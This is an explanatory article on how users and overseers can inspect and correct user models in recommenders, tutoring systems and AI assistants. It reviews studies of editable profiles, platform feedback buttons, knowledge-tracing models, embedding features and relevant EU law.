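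An experiment could separate the three causes. Participants like Ruth would first explain what they want to change, then edit their profiles themselves, with a random half seeing a preview of the effects before confirming. A specialist in the recommender would make a separate edit from each explanation. If the specialist's edits worked better than the participants', the participants knew what they wanted but had trouble translating it into the profile. If previews closed that gap, the main problem was that people couldn't see what their edits did. If the specialist carried out Ruth's wishes exactly but she disliked the resulting films, she had probably been wrong about what she wanted.

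## Whether an edited profile changes the recommendations

Correcting a profile helps only if the correction changes the recommendations. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Noah Mamie and Laurin van den Bergh edited the text profile used by a recommender, replacing a love of romantic comedies with a love of crime thrillers. The number of crime titles in the top 50 recommendations rose from 14 to 15.

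### An editable profile that barely affects the ranking

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) introduced this recommender, UPR, to replace unreadable user vectors with text. UPR finds the features that matter most in a person's reviews, such as the acting in a film or the pool at a hotel. It favours those the person mentions often and rates consistently high or low. A language model writes a profile of at most 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) from up to 25 of the reviews. A smaller model, GPT-2, uses the profile and an item's title to predict the person's rating from 1 to 5.

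The profile is the only information GPT-2 gets about the person. UPR was slightly less accurate than matrix factorisation, with a root-mean-square error of 0.941 against 0.925 on Amazon's films and TV shows, and 0.804 against 0.786 on hotels.

Ramos and colleagues also had a language model add a liking for some feature to 200 profiles that did not mention it. More items with that feature then reached the top ten. Changing an existing like to a dislike had only a minor effect, which they attributed to training data in which the average rating was 4 out of 5 and few profiles expressed any dislikes.

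Mamie and van den Bergh got similar accuracy but a much less encouraging result for edits. They started with a profile describing a fan of romantic comedies, rewrote it to name crime and mystery thrillers as the favourite genre, and compared the predicted ratings of 110 titles in each of three genres:

| Genre | Average rating before the edit | After the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.096 | 4.155 | +0.059 |
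| Action | 4.008 | 4.074 | +0.066 |
| Crime | 3.999 | 4.085 | +0.086 |

The edit raised every genre's average rating by a similar amount, and the differences between the three increases were small enough to be due to chance. Romance still had the highest average.

A breakdown of the predictions helps to explain this:

predicted rating = overall average + profile effect + title effect + interaction

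The profile effect is the same for every title, so it cancels out when UPR compares two titles for one person. An edit can change their order only through the interaction, which depends on the particular combination of profile and title. Across 25 profiles and 24 titles, the profile effect accounted for 48.5% of the variation in predicted ratings and the interaction for 16.1%. When UPR was given only titles, without descriptions, the interaction's share fell to 4.1%. An edit to Ruth's profile could therefore raise all her predicted ratings slightly without changing where horror ranks.

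To check whether GPT-2 had simply failed to capture the meaning of the new text, Mamie and van den Bergh then changed the network's internal numbers directly, shifting them in the direction that separates crime fans from romance fans. A simple classifier that read these numbers had given the profile a 6% chance of belonging to a crime fan. After the change it gave 100%, but the average rank of crime titles moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330. The classifier's reversal is unsurprising, because the researchers had added the difference it detects. The nearly unchanged ranking shows that UPR makes little use of this information when it scores titles.

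### Why the training objective is the likely cause

Mamie and van den Bergh next tested whether UPR could rank a title a person had liked above 99 titles the person had never reviewed. A score of 1 means the liked title always came first, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Recommender | Trained to predict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorisation | Which items a person chooses | 0.806 |
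| Most popular titles | No personal training | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorisation | Ratings | 0.547 |
| UPR, titles only | Ratings | 0.542 |
| UPR, titles and descriptions | Ratings | 0.510 |

With descriptions, UPR was no better than guessing, and far worse than recommending the same popular titles to everyone. This did not show in its rating error results, which were good, because those tests covered only titles the person had already chosen and reviewed. UPR could do well on them by learning which people give high ratings and which titles receive them.

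UPR's training data had the same gap. Someone who avoids crime thrillers rarely reviews any, so the data contained few examples of a person and a title that did not suit each other. A model trained for ranking also uses the titles people did not choose, and learns to rank the chosen ones above them. Ordinary matrix factorisation, which has no text profile, did almost as badly as UPR when trained on ratings, so Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective and not the profile.

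That diagnosis is convincing, but they did not retrain UPR for ranking to confirm it. TEARS and CCBR offer it some indirect support, since both learn from people's choices and do respond to edits. The edit test also used only one starting profile, so it could have missed a weak effect that might still have appeared in Ramos and colleagues' average over 200 users. Mamie and van den Bergh still conclude that users can steer UPR's predictions by editing their profiles, although their results show that users have very little control over the ranking.

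UPR also shows that a bottleneck does not guarantee correctability. The model had no side channel that could override the edited profile, but it had never learned to match the content of the profile with the content of the titles.

### Asking for more and asking for less

SteerEval, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests edits on a much wider range of topics. It covers 19 film genres and 75 content warnings, such as one for a dog's death. For each of the 94 topics, the researchers edited the profiles of ten users, which gave 940 scenarios for requests for more of a topic and 940 for requests for less. In each scenario, the system ranked 50 films that involved the topic and 50 that did not.

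They measured the change in AUC, counting films on the topic as relevant. A successful request for more of these films raises AUC, and a successful request for fewer lowers it.

| Ranking method | Asking for more | Asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each film | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Embedding similarity | +0.064 | +0.047 |
| Language model, with the topic labelled on each film | +0.130 | −0.168 |

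With 50 films on each side, a change of 0.02 in AUC moves the films on a topic by one place on average. A request for less therefore pushed them down by only 1.3 places out of 100 when the language model scored the films. The embedding ranker, which treats a request for less as a request for more, moved them up by 2.4 places.

The effect of an edit varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. With the language model, requests for less of a genre changed the AUC by −0.065, compared with −0.017 for content warnings. Asking not to see films where the dog dies changed it by only −0.001. A film's genre is easy to guess from its title and description, but a short description rarely reveals that a dog dies.

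Labels largely solved this problem. When the researchers told the language model whether each film involved the topic, the effect of asking for less increased tenfold for content warnings, to −0.172. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards, and a larger one would probably know more plots without labels. But a service with reliable labels can also remove the films a user wants to avoid, which gives a firmer guarantee than lowering their scores.

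Having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence at the end, with a change of −0.038 for requests for less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a rewrite removes statements that contradict the request. If Ruth adds "no horror" but leaves "a strong recent taste for horror" in place, the profile gives the ranker contradictory information.

Editing a profile had mostly small side effects. In most conditions, the film each person actually watched next moved by less than one place in a ranking of 50 films that the edit should have affected equally. The exception was a request for more of a topic that the film involved, after which the film fell by 3.4 places.

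### YouTube's buttons

Large services have long offered buttons instead of editable profiles. Reachability measures what people could achieve with an ideal set of choices, but an audit can test what happens when they press these buttons.

The largest such test is *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study of YouTube for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* describes the method. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos, and the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, the button either sent YouTube one of four standard signals, such as "Dislike", or did nothing. A further group had no extra button.

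The study ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 participants, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos, and counted those that did as bad. Tubefilter (2022) gives the rates of bad recommendations, and Mozilla gives the share that each signal prevented:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations | Share prevented |
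|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

These rates come from pairs of videos at high risk of being similar, so 39% is not the share of people's recommendations that were bad, and only the comparison between groups is informative. Random assignment makes that comparison strong evidence that the signals had some effect and that even the best one prevented less than half of the unwanted recommendations.

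Mozilla also reports that one participant removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. Similar medical stories were still appearing one, two and three months later.

The study's definition of success is open to dispute. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports YouTube's reply that the tools block a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. By that standard, recommending a similar video from another channel is not a failure. Mozilla also concedes that what people watched after rejecting a video may have justified some of the later recommendations. But someone who presses "Not interested" may well be rejecting the topic, and YouTube offered no other tool for doing that.

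A second test from the same year found much larger effects. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) describes a test run with automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then used one method to remove the topic, up to 40 times. "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77%, and "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%.

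The two studies' results probably differ so much because their users behaved differently. The automated accounts pressed the button whenever the topic appeared on the homepage, and they did not go back to watching it. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, and otherwise used YouTube as they liked. Liu and colleagues measured what a very persistent user can achieve, while Mozilla's figures are closer to what people get from occasional use.

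The studies also disagree about which button works best. "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective in Mozilla's test but much less effective than "Not interested" in the other. Liu and colleagues found that the channel button removed almost all the videos from the blocked channels but left similar videos from other channels, so its score depends on whether a study measures recommendations from the channel or on the topic. Their study used only five accounts for each combination of topic and button, so its exact percentages are uncertain.

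No button significantly reduced how often the topic appeared in the suggestions beside a video. Watching videos about the topic had not consistently increased it there either, perhaps because those suggestions depend more on the video that is playing. A correction can therefore work on one page of a service without visibly affecting another.

Many people never try the feedback buttons. In a survey of American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that only about 29% of users in one data set from the Chinese video service Kuaishou had given any negative feedback, although the average user had watched 7,417 videos. With so few explicit complaints, a recommender has to learn mostly from what people watch.

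### When a TikTok account watches the topic again

Neither YouTube study could isolate what happens when someone rejects a topic and the account then plays it again. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this on TikTok by copying accounts. They recorded the viewing data that one automated account sent to TikTok, then sent the same data from new accounts, which received similarly personalised feeds. The copies could then behave differently, so differences between their feeds showed the effect of that behaviour.

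The original accounts watched every video they saw on cooking, fitness or sports betting. Cooking soon made up 44.5% of one account's feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. In an initial test on cooking, the copies then handled their next 200 videos in one of three ways:

| Response to cooking videos | Cooking's share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
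| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Using "Not Interested" made the feed statistically indistinguishable from an unpersonalised one, even though the system is learned and has no readable profile. However, users can reach the button only through the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video.

In the main experiment, which covered all three topics, some copies rejected a topic for 200 videos and then went back to watching it. Others continued to reject it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if the account that had gone back received significantly more of the topic than the one that had not:

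| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Choosing "Not Interested" therefore had a more lasting effect than skipping, but later viewing could still override it. The effect may also be less durable than it appeared in the 10 runs where it held. An account with almost no cooking videos in its feed had few chances to start watching them again, and each test ended after another 200 videos.

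The findings may also become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits of TikTok and found that many results did not hold up for long.

### Instructions in plain language

Large platforms have recently begun to show people some of the interests inferred about them and to accept written instructions. The Star's *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) reports that Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" in December 2025. It lists topics inferred from a person's viewing history and lets them ask for more or less of each. Meta says that recommendations adjust in real time. A reporter who tried it for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* was surprised by how quickly the videos seemed to change, but the system had labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. Mistakes like this limit how precisely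 people can steer recommendations by topic.

Facebook followed on 13 October 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people can write a public post to "Dear Algo" saying what they want to see.

Meta discloses little about how it weighs these requests against behaviour. According to Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, the company says that Facebook combines written instructions with its existing signals and that recommendations can change within the same session. Ruth's "no horror" would then be one influence among many, much like the text in a recommender with a side channel. Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, says that people can enter topics they want more or less of on "Your Algorithm" and "Dear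 Algo". It doesn't say how much weight a request carries or how long it lasts, although it does say that "snoozing" suggested posts lasts for 30 days.

The effect of an instruction could also change without the user doing anything. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* says that several models work together to select recommended posts, and that the models and their inputs change frequently. A quick change in recommendations on the first day is therefore weak evidence that the instruction will have the same effect over the following month.

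The social network Bluesky has tried building the whole feed from an instruction. The Next Web's *Bluesky's new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) describes Attie, a separate app in which people tell an AI assistant what kind of feed they want. It launched in March 2026 by invitation only. If only the description determined a feed's contents, no amount of viewing could override it, but the feed would also miss any interest the user forgot to mention.

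### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

A service that treats an instruction as one more piece of evidence will eventually forget it if the contrary behaviour continues. In the two-axis version of Ruth's account, nine horror films gave horror a score of 0.90, and one comedy gave comedy a score of 0.50. Suppose the service counts her request for no horror as 20 dislikes, and her housemate keeps watching:

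| Further horror films | Horror | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.37 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At nine horror films a fortnight, horror catches up with comedy after about twelve weeks. Ruth would see her correction work at once and then gradually fail, with no explanation. A larger weight would only delay this. To prevent it, the service has to store her request as a rule that viewing can't change.

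Permanent rules also have a drawback, because people's tastes change and many will forget an instruction they gave two years ago. Ruth might come to like horror and never learn that an old setting is hiding it from her. More horror films on her account could mean that her tastes have changed, that her housemate is back, or that she is giving in to something she wanted to avoid, and the viewing record would look the same in all three cases.

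Trattner, who studies news recommenders, would let people choose between different kinds of request. A general preference for less of a topic could keep adapting to the user's behaviour. An explicit removal or pause should last for its stated period unless the user changes it, even if they read one related article. This would let someone avoid disaster videos for a month without losing the local newspaper they follow. Trattner also notes that the European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend feedback controls with lasting effects.

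This division is sensible because one of the two possible mistakes is easier to fix than the other. If Ruth stops disliking horror but the rule remains, she can delete it in seconds, provided that the service still displays it. If viewing gradually overrides her instruction, she has to notice the change and repeat the instruction, perhaps every few months. The service could also ask her when the evidence conflicts, for instance after six horror films in a week: "You asked us not to recommend horror. Do you still want that?" Her answer would resolve the conflict, which the viewing record alone cannot do, as long as Ruth sees the question rather than her housemate.

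## What overseers can find and fix across many users

Ruth can object to the horror films on her own account, but she can't tell whether the service makes the same mistake for thousands of other users. That takes an overseer, someone other than the user, such as a developer or auditor, who is responsible for the model's errors. The best-documented examples come from tutoring, because a symbolic model lets overseers trace many pupils' mistakes to one named skill.

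### Learning curves and badly defined skills

Tutoring software that tracks mastery needs a list of skills and a record of which skill each step of an exercise requires. Experts usually write the list, and they can miss distinctions that matter to beginners. When they do, the software gives every pupil the wrong mix of practice. If "circle area" should have been two skills, a pupil who struggles with it will probably decide that she is bad at circles and not suspect the skill list.

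A learning curve can reveal the fault. It plots pupils' average error rate against the number of times they have practised a skill, and it should fall fairly smoothly. Suppose the error rates on the first six circle problems are 30%, 24%, 55%, 18%, 48% and 14%, and that the third and fifth problems give the area and ask for the radius, while the others do the reverse. Pupils seem to be learning very little when all six problems are plotted as one skill, but the error rate falls within each type, from 55% to 48% on the third and fifth problems and from 30% to 14% on the others.

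*Going Beyond Better Data Prediction to Create Explanatory Models of Educational Data* (Liu and Koedinger, 2017) describes a case from a geometry tutor. The learning curve for a skill called "compose-by-addition" was bumpy and showed no apparent learning. Researchers examined the 20 steps with this label and divided them among three skills, and this division predicted students' answers better. In a 2013 classroom experiment, half the students used a unit redesigned around the new skills and half used the original. The redesigned unit brought students to mastery more efficiently and taught them more about planning how to break down a problem.

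People found that split by inspecting graphs. *Learning Factors Analysis* (Cen, Koedinger and Junker, 2006) introduced a program that searches for such splits. It relies on a simple logistic model, which for a step that needs one skill is:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ + β + γN

Here θ is the student's ability, β is how easy the skill is, γ is how much each round of practice helps, and N is the number of earlier rounds. The program starts from an existing skill list and a set of possible difficulties that people have proposed, such as "the result is negative". It splits, merges or adds skills, refits the model and keeps the changes that improve the predictions enough to justify the extra complexity. One common criterion, AIC, penalizes each added parameter. Splitting one skill into two adds a β and a γ, so under AIC the program keeps the split only if the log-likelihood of the students'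 answers rises by more than 2.

In *Automated Student Model Improvement*, Koedinger, McLaughlin and Stamper ran the search on eleven data sets, from maths tutors to language learning, and found better models for at least ten of them.

### From a split skill to a better lesson

More accurate predictions don't guarantee better teaching. In *Closing the loop* (2017), Liu and Koedinger reported what they believed was the first classroom test of a skill split discovered by a program. Using old geometry data, the program had separated finding a circle's area from finding its radius, but had made no such split for rectangles, triangles or parallelograms. Liu and Koedinger guessed that the hidden difficulty was knowing when to take a square root.

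If so, squares should cause the same trouble. The original data had no problems that gave a square's area and asked for its side, but newer data from 82 students did. On the first attempt, the students got 89% of forward circle problems right and 72% of backward ones. For squares, they got 86% and 59%.

Splitting the skills for circles and squares reduced the root-mean-square prediction error by only about 0.4%, from 0.2821 to 0.2809. Someone choosing between models on accuracy alone might have ignored the split.

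For the classroom test, Liu and Koedinger built two versions of a geometry tutor and randomly assigned students at a high school near Pittsburgh to one or the other. The redesigned version tracked the backward problems separately and added hints about square roots. These are the results for the 91 students who completed both tests:

| Tutor | Score before | Score after | Backward circle and square problems practised |
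|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 73% | 5.75 |
| Redesigned | 64% | 85% | 13.4 |

Adjusted for the first test, the gain from the redesign was about nine percentage points. Students spent similar amounts of time on the two versions, so extra time probably doesn't explain the gain. But the hints might explain part of it, because the experiment changed both the hints and the skill list.

That confound also shows why a readable model is useful. A tutor that simply copied the program's discovery would have split circles and left squares alone, and nobody would have known to write a hint about square roots.

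The method has been less successful on units that researchers did not choose for obvious faults. In *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Lyu, Borchers and colleagues (2026) redesigned four units of a middle-school maths tutor, chosen by topic. Records from 103 earlier students revealed some hidden skills. Reading a point between the labelled lines of a graph was harder than reading one on a line, and equations with negative terms were harder than the tutor assumed.

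In a study with 123 students, each student used both versions in random order. Test scores rose by 21 percentage points with the original and 20 with the redesign. By the model's estimate, students mastered more skills in total with the redesign (7.6 against 6.0), but the redesign taught five extra skills, and average mastery per skill did not differ significantly. Lyu and colleagues point out that students had only six sessions of about 20 minutes and that the test had no questions on reading between the lines of a graph. These limits could plausibly have kept a benefit from showing, but for now the evidence that finding hidden skills improves learning comes from a few well-chosen units.

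### When readable numbers mislead

An overseer can read every number in Bayesian knowledge tracing and still draw the wrong conclusion about what pupils know. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, gave several sets of settings that produce the same average performance but different levels of mastery. Two of them share a learning rate of 0.10 and a slip rate of 0.05, and differ as follows:

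| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mastery | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Guess rate | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average success on question 1 | 53% | 53% |
| Average success on question 10 | 79% | 79% |
| Average mastery at question 10 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Model A attributes early right answers to knowledge, while Model B attributes many to guessing. The average pupil passes 95% mastery after 21 rounds of practice in Model A and 25 in Model B. Both models fit the same learning curve, so the graph that reveals a badly defined skill can't show how many pupils have mastered it.

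Beck and Chang went too far in concluding that no amount of performance data could settle which model was right. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2013) states that the settings share an error rate averaged over students, and individual students' sequences of answers contain more information than the average. Model A does not allow for guessing, so a pupil who gets the first question right must have known the skill, and her chance of getting the next one right is 95%. Under Model B, it is 74%. After a wrong first answer, her chance is 15% under Model A and 39% under Model B. A few hundred pupils' first two answers would easily show which model fits better.

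Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) proved in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* that the data determine the model's settings under mild conditions. They argue that overseers should worry instead about settings that fit the data best but contradict what their names mean. For example, a fitted model might imply that pupils who know a skill usually get it wrong. This can happen when pupils learn in a way the model does not allow for, such as gradually instead of all at once.

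Beck and Chang found implausible settings when they fitted the model to data from 360 children using a reading tutor, treating each of 3,532 words as a skill. The ordinary fit implied that the average child would need to meet the word "Rome" 5,306 times to master it, and about a quarter of the words had learning rates close to zero. When they started the fit with reasonable expectations about learning, the figure for "Rome" fell to 16, although AUC rose only from 0.614 to 0.620.

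The number 5,306 alerted people to a problem with the first model that they would hardly have noticed from its accuracy. An overseer can notice an absurd estimate only if the model expresses it in terms people understand. Even then, the names can mislead. In the reading tutor, the "guess rate" was high mostly because the speech recogniser often accepted words that children had misread.

### Slower learners

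A model with sensible settings can also suit the average student but fail others. *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) uses simulations to show that Bayesian knowledge tracing can treat groups of students inequitably when developers fit one model to everybody or when the model makes wrong assumptions about learning.

Take the tutor from the fractions example, which assumes that every pupil learns at a rate of 0.15. Suppose that some pupils really learn at a rate of 0.03 and others at 0.40. One pupil of each kind gets two questions wrong and then three right. The table compares the tutor's estimate of mastery with the estimates it would make if it knew each pupil's learning rate:

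| Answers so far | Tutor's estimate | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong, two right | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Two wrong, three right | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

If the tutor ends practice at 0.95, it moves both pupils on after the fifth question. The fast learner has done one more question than she needed. The slow learner still has about a one in six chance of not having learned the skill, which her next unit may require. She is unlikely to complain, because the tutor has just told her she has mastered fractions.

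Doroudi and Brunskill found the same weakness in the popular rule that a student has mastered a skill after several right answers in a row. The logistic model behind Learning Factors Analysis may be fairer because it gives each student a separate ability score, though it assumes that all students learn a given skill at the same rate.

Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, found that the models they tested on data from real pupils performed almost equally well across demographic groups and combinations of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but every such group includes slow learners, so a model could perform equally well across groups and still move all the slow learners on too early. An overseer should also group pupils by how quickly they learned and compare how much they remember after the tutor has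 marked them as finished.

### Experiments on a network

Overseers can improve teaching without understanding a model's contents. Liu and Koedinger cite a learned detector of pupils who "game the system", for example by guessing until the tutor accepts an answer. Nobody had interpreted what the detector had learned, but when it flagged a pupil, an animated character intervened. Pupils who got these interventions gamed the system less and learned more than those who did not.

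Overseers can look for a network's errors by giving it simulated pupils' answers and checking its predictions. Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, simulated a pupil who answered 100 questions on one skill correctly, then repeated this for several skills. Deep knowledge tracing ended up in nearly the same internal state each time. After 20 correct answers on any one of three skills, it predicted success on most of the other skills. The network seemed to be estimating a single general ability without retaining which skill the pupil had practised. A teacher who relied on it might let a pupil who was good at fractions skip decimals.

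They also rearranged real pupils' records to mix questions on different skills more, while keeping the order within each skill. This would not change the predictions of a separate Bayesian model for each skill. On one version of the ASSISTments data, however, the network's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Performance factors analysis, a readable model, scored 0.73 on the original records. Much of the network's advantage on this data came from the order of the exercises. That order can carry real information about a pupil's concentration, but using it also means that three mistakes on one topic can lower her predicted success on an unrelated one.

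Some errors are visible in a single pupil's record. Ding and Larson saw predictions fall after a correct answer. Yeung and Yeung had reported the same problem in 2018, in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, along with estimates that jumped up and down between questions. They changed what the network minimises during training to:

prediction error + λ₁ × (error on the answer just given) + λ₂ × (average change) + λ₃ × (average squared change)

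The second term measures the error in the network's prediction of the answer it has just been given. If a pupil has answered correctly and the network now gives her a 60% chance of getting the same question right, the term is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. At 80% it is 0.22, so training pushes the estimate up after right answers and down after wrong ones. The last two terms penalise swings in the predictions for all skills.

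Yeung and Yeung reported that the penalties reduced both problems without making predictions of the next answer worse. However, the penalties only discourage falls in the estimate after a right answer, whereas the classic Bayesian model normally rules them out. Too large a penalty on change would also stop the network from reacting when a pupil suddenly understands something.

Adding a readable output gives overseers another check. Girard and colleagues suggest plotting learning curves from their hybrid network's ability estimates to see whether the estimates show pupils improving. If the curve stays flat while test scores rise, something is wrong, though the curve won't show the cause.

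### Named features in recommender embeddings

Overseers can search a recommender's embeddings for features with recognisable meanings, even though the embeddings have no skill list to inspect. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a named property from an embedding. To build one for horror, a developer collects the vectors of users who say they like horror and users who say they don't. The developer then fits weights w and a constant b so that, for each user's vector p, w · p + b is positive for the first group and negative for the second. The weights give a direction in the vector space.

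A probe finds only the properties that someone thought to look for. It can also find information that the recommender barely uses, as happened with the crime-fan classifier in UPR.

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without a list of names. It turns an embedding p into a longer set of feature strengths h, then tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

h = ReLU(Ep + c)

p̂ = Dh + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise:

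‖p − p̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The penalty keeps most strengths at zero, so each user's vector becomes a sum of a few directions, each a column of D. People or a language model then name each feature by examining the users and items for which it is strongest. If a feature is strong for *Halloween*, *The Ring* and *Hereditary* but for few other films, "horror" is a reasonable name.

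To adjust a feature, the developer moves the user's vector along that feature's direction. Suppose the horror feature has the direction (−0.2, 0.4, 0.9) and a strength of 0.4 for Ruth. Removing it changes her vector from (0.6, −0.3, 0.5) to (0.68, −0.46, 0.14). The horror film's score falls from 0.58 to 0.29, and the science fiction film's from 0.75 to 0.61. This edit lowers the science fiction film's score by about half as much as the horror film's, whereas setting her third number to zero lowered it by three-quarters as much.

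How the service makes the edit also affects accuracy. If it replaces Ruth's vector with the rebuilt one, any information the autoencoder failed to capture is lost, even if nobody changes a feature. Adding only the intended change to her original vector avoids this loss.

Research on recommenders suggests that such edits can work. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy and colleagues, 2025) found that the extracted features were easier to interpret than the network's original numbers, and that adjusting them changed recommendations in the intended direction. *Opening the Black Box* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2025) used the method to reduce the tendency to recommend already popular items, an error that affects all users. The researchers invented some users who liked only popular items and others who liked only unpopular ones, found the features that distinguished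 the two groups, and adjusted the most biased features. On two public data sets, less popular items got a fairer share of recommendations with little loss of accuracy.

Overseers can name a feature once and then examine it in every account. For example, they could count the accounts where horror suddenly became strong for two weeks and then faded. But a name is only a guess about what a feature contains, and "horror" might also cover thrillers or films that people watch late at night. Adjusting a feature for everyone can also reduce accuracy slightly on average but greatly for a minority, such as people who really do prefer hits. Before making such a change, an overseer should test it on a random sample of users and check which other recommendations it affects.

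### What European law requires

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay, and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. However, European law does not require a user model to be readable.

How far this covers inferences is uncertain. In *YS* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), it took a broader view, holding that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. It added that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a candidate can't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers after the exam. By the same reasoning, a pupil could not demand that a tutoring system change her wrong answers, though she might object if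 it had recorded her brother's answers as hers.

Ruth's case is harder. The service could argue that "likes horror: 0.9" was meant to predict what her account will play, not to describe her. If the service holds only a vector, she would also struggle to show which part of it is inaccurate. Her strongest claim is probably about the viewing history, which attributes nine films to the wrong person.

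The GDPR gives people further rights when an automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Film recommendations would rarely have such effects, but a system that decides which pupils enter a school might. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit check, the court ruled that the person must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the GDPR's definition of personal data, a change that could affect which inferences these rights cover.

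The Digital Services Act regulates recommenders more directly. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, why those parameters matter, and any options users have for changing them. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer the option of recommendations that aren't based on profiling. These duties apply to services that publish other people's content, such as YouTube and TikTok, so they probably wouldn't cover a film service with its own licensed catalogue.

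A platform can meet the disclosure duty with a general statement such as "we consider what you have watched", which would not tell Ruth that it has inferred she likes horror. Article 40 may be more useful to overseers. It lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, and detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Researchers could look for errors that recur across accounts in this data, but the law does not require platforms to store their user models in a form that researchers can interpret.

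## User models in AI assistants

An AI assistant can have several models of the same user at once, and its memory page shows only some of them. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant for films like *Hereditary* because she is planning her housemate's birthday. The assistant might save the note "User likes horror films." It also keeps the conversation, which it may look up later. While it writes a reply, the numbers inside its network may encode unwritten guesses about Ruth, such as her age. Some experimental systems also learn a vector, or a set of network weights, for each user.

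If Ruth corrects the saved note, the effect on each of these is different:

| User model | Can Ruth read it? | Effect of correcting the note |
|---|---|---|
| Saved list or summary | Yes, though a summary may be incomplete | Changes it directly |
| Past conversations | Yes | None |
| Guesses inside the network | No | Indirect, if the new text influences them |
| Learned vector or weights | No | None, unless the service recalculates them using the correction |

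The saved note works like a recommender's text profile, and the other three can act as side channels around it.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people change

Claude saves what it remembers as separate topics while a person chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the settings page lists everything Claude remembers. People can edit or delete any topic, and the change applies to every later conversation. By default, Claude does not store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics.

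ChatGPT now shows most people a summary of its memory about them. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* calls it a "high-level view" that may omit details, including some that ChatGPT can still use. People can type a correction or select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but does not delete its source. ChatGPT may also list sources under a reply, such as an old chat or an email, but the list may not include everything that shaped the reply.

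Gemini keeps a list of instructions and facts that people have asked it to save. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to edit or delete them. A separate feature generates "personalized insights" from past chats. Google tells people to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using information in it, so they may have to lose a useful conversation to correct one bad inference.

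Removing a fact completely takes more than one step in each assistant:

| Assistant | What to delete or disconnect |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The summary entry, any saved memory, the chats, and any files or connected apps that contain the fact |
| Claude | The topic, and the chats if Claude can search them |
| Gemini | Any saved instruction, the chats, and any connected app that contains the fact |

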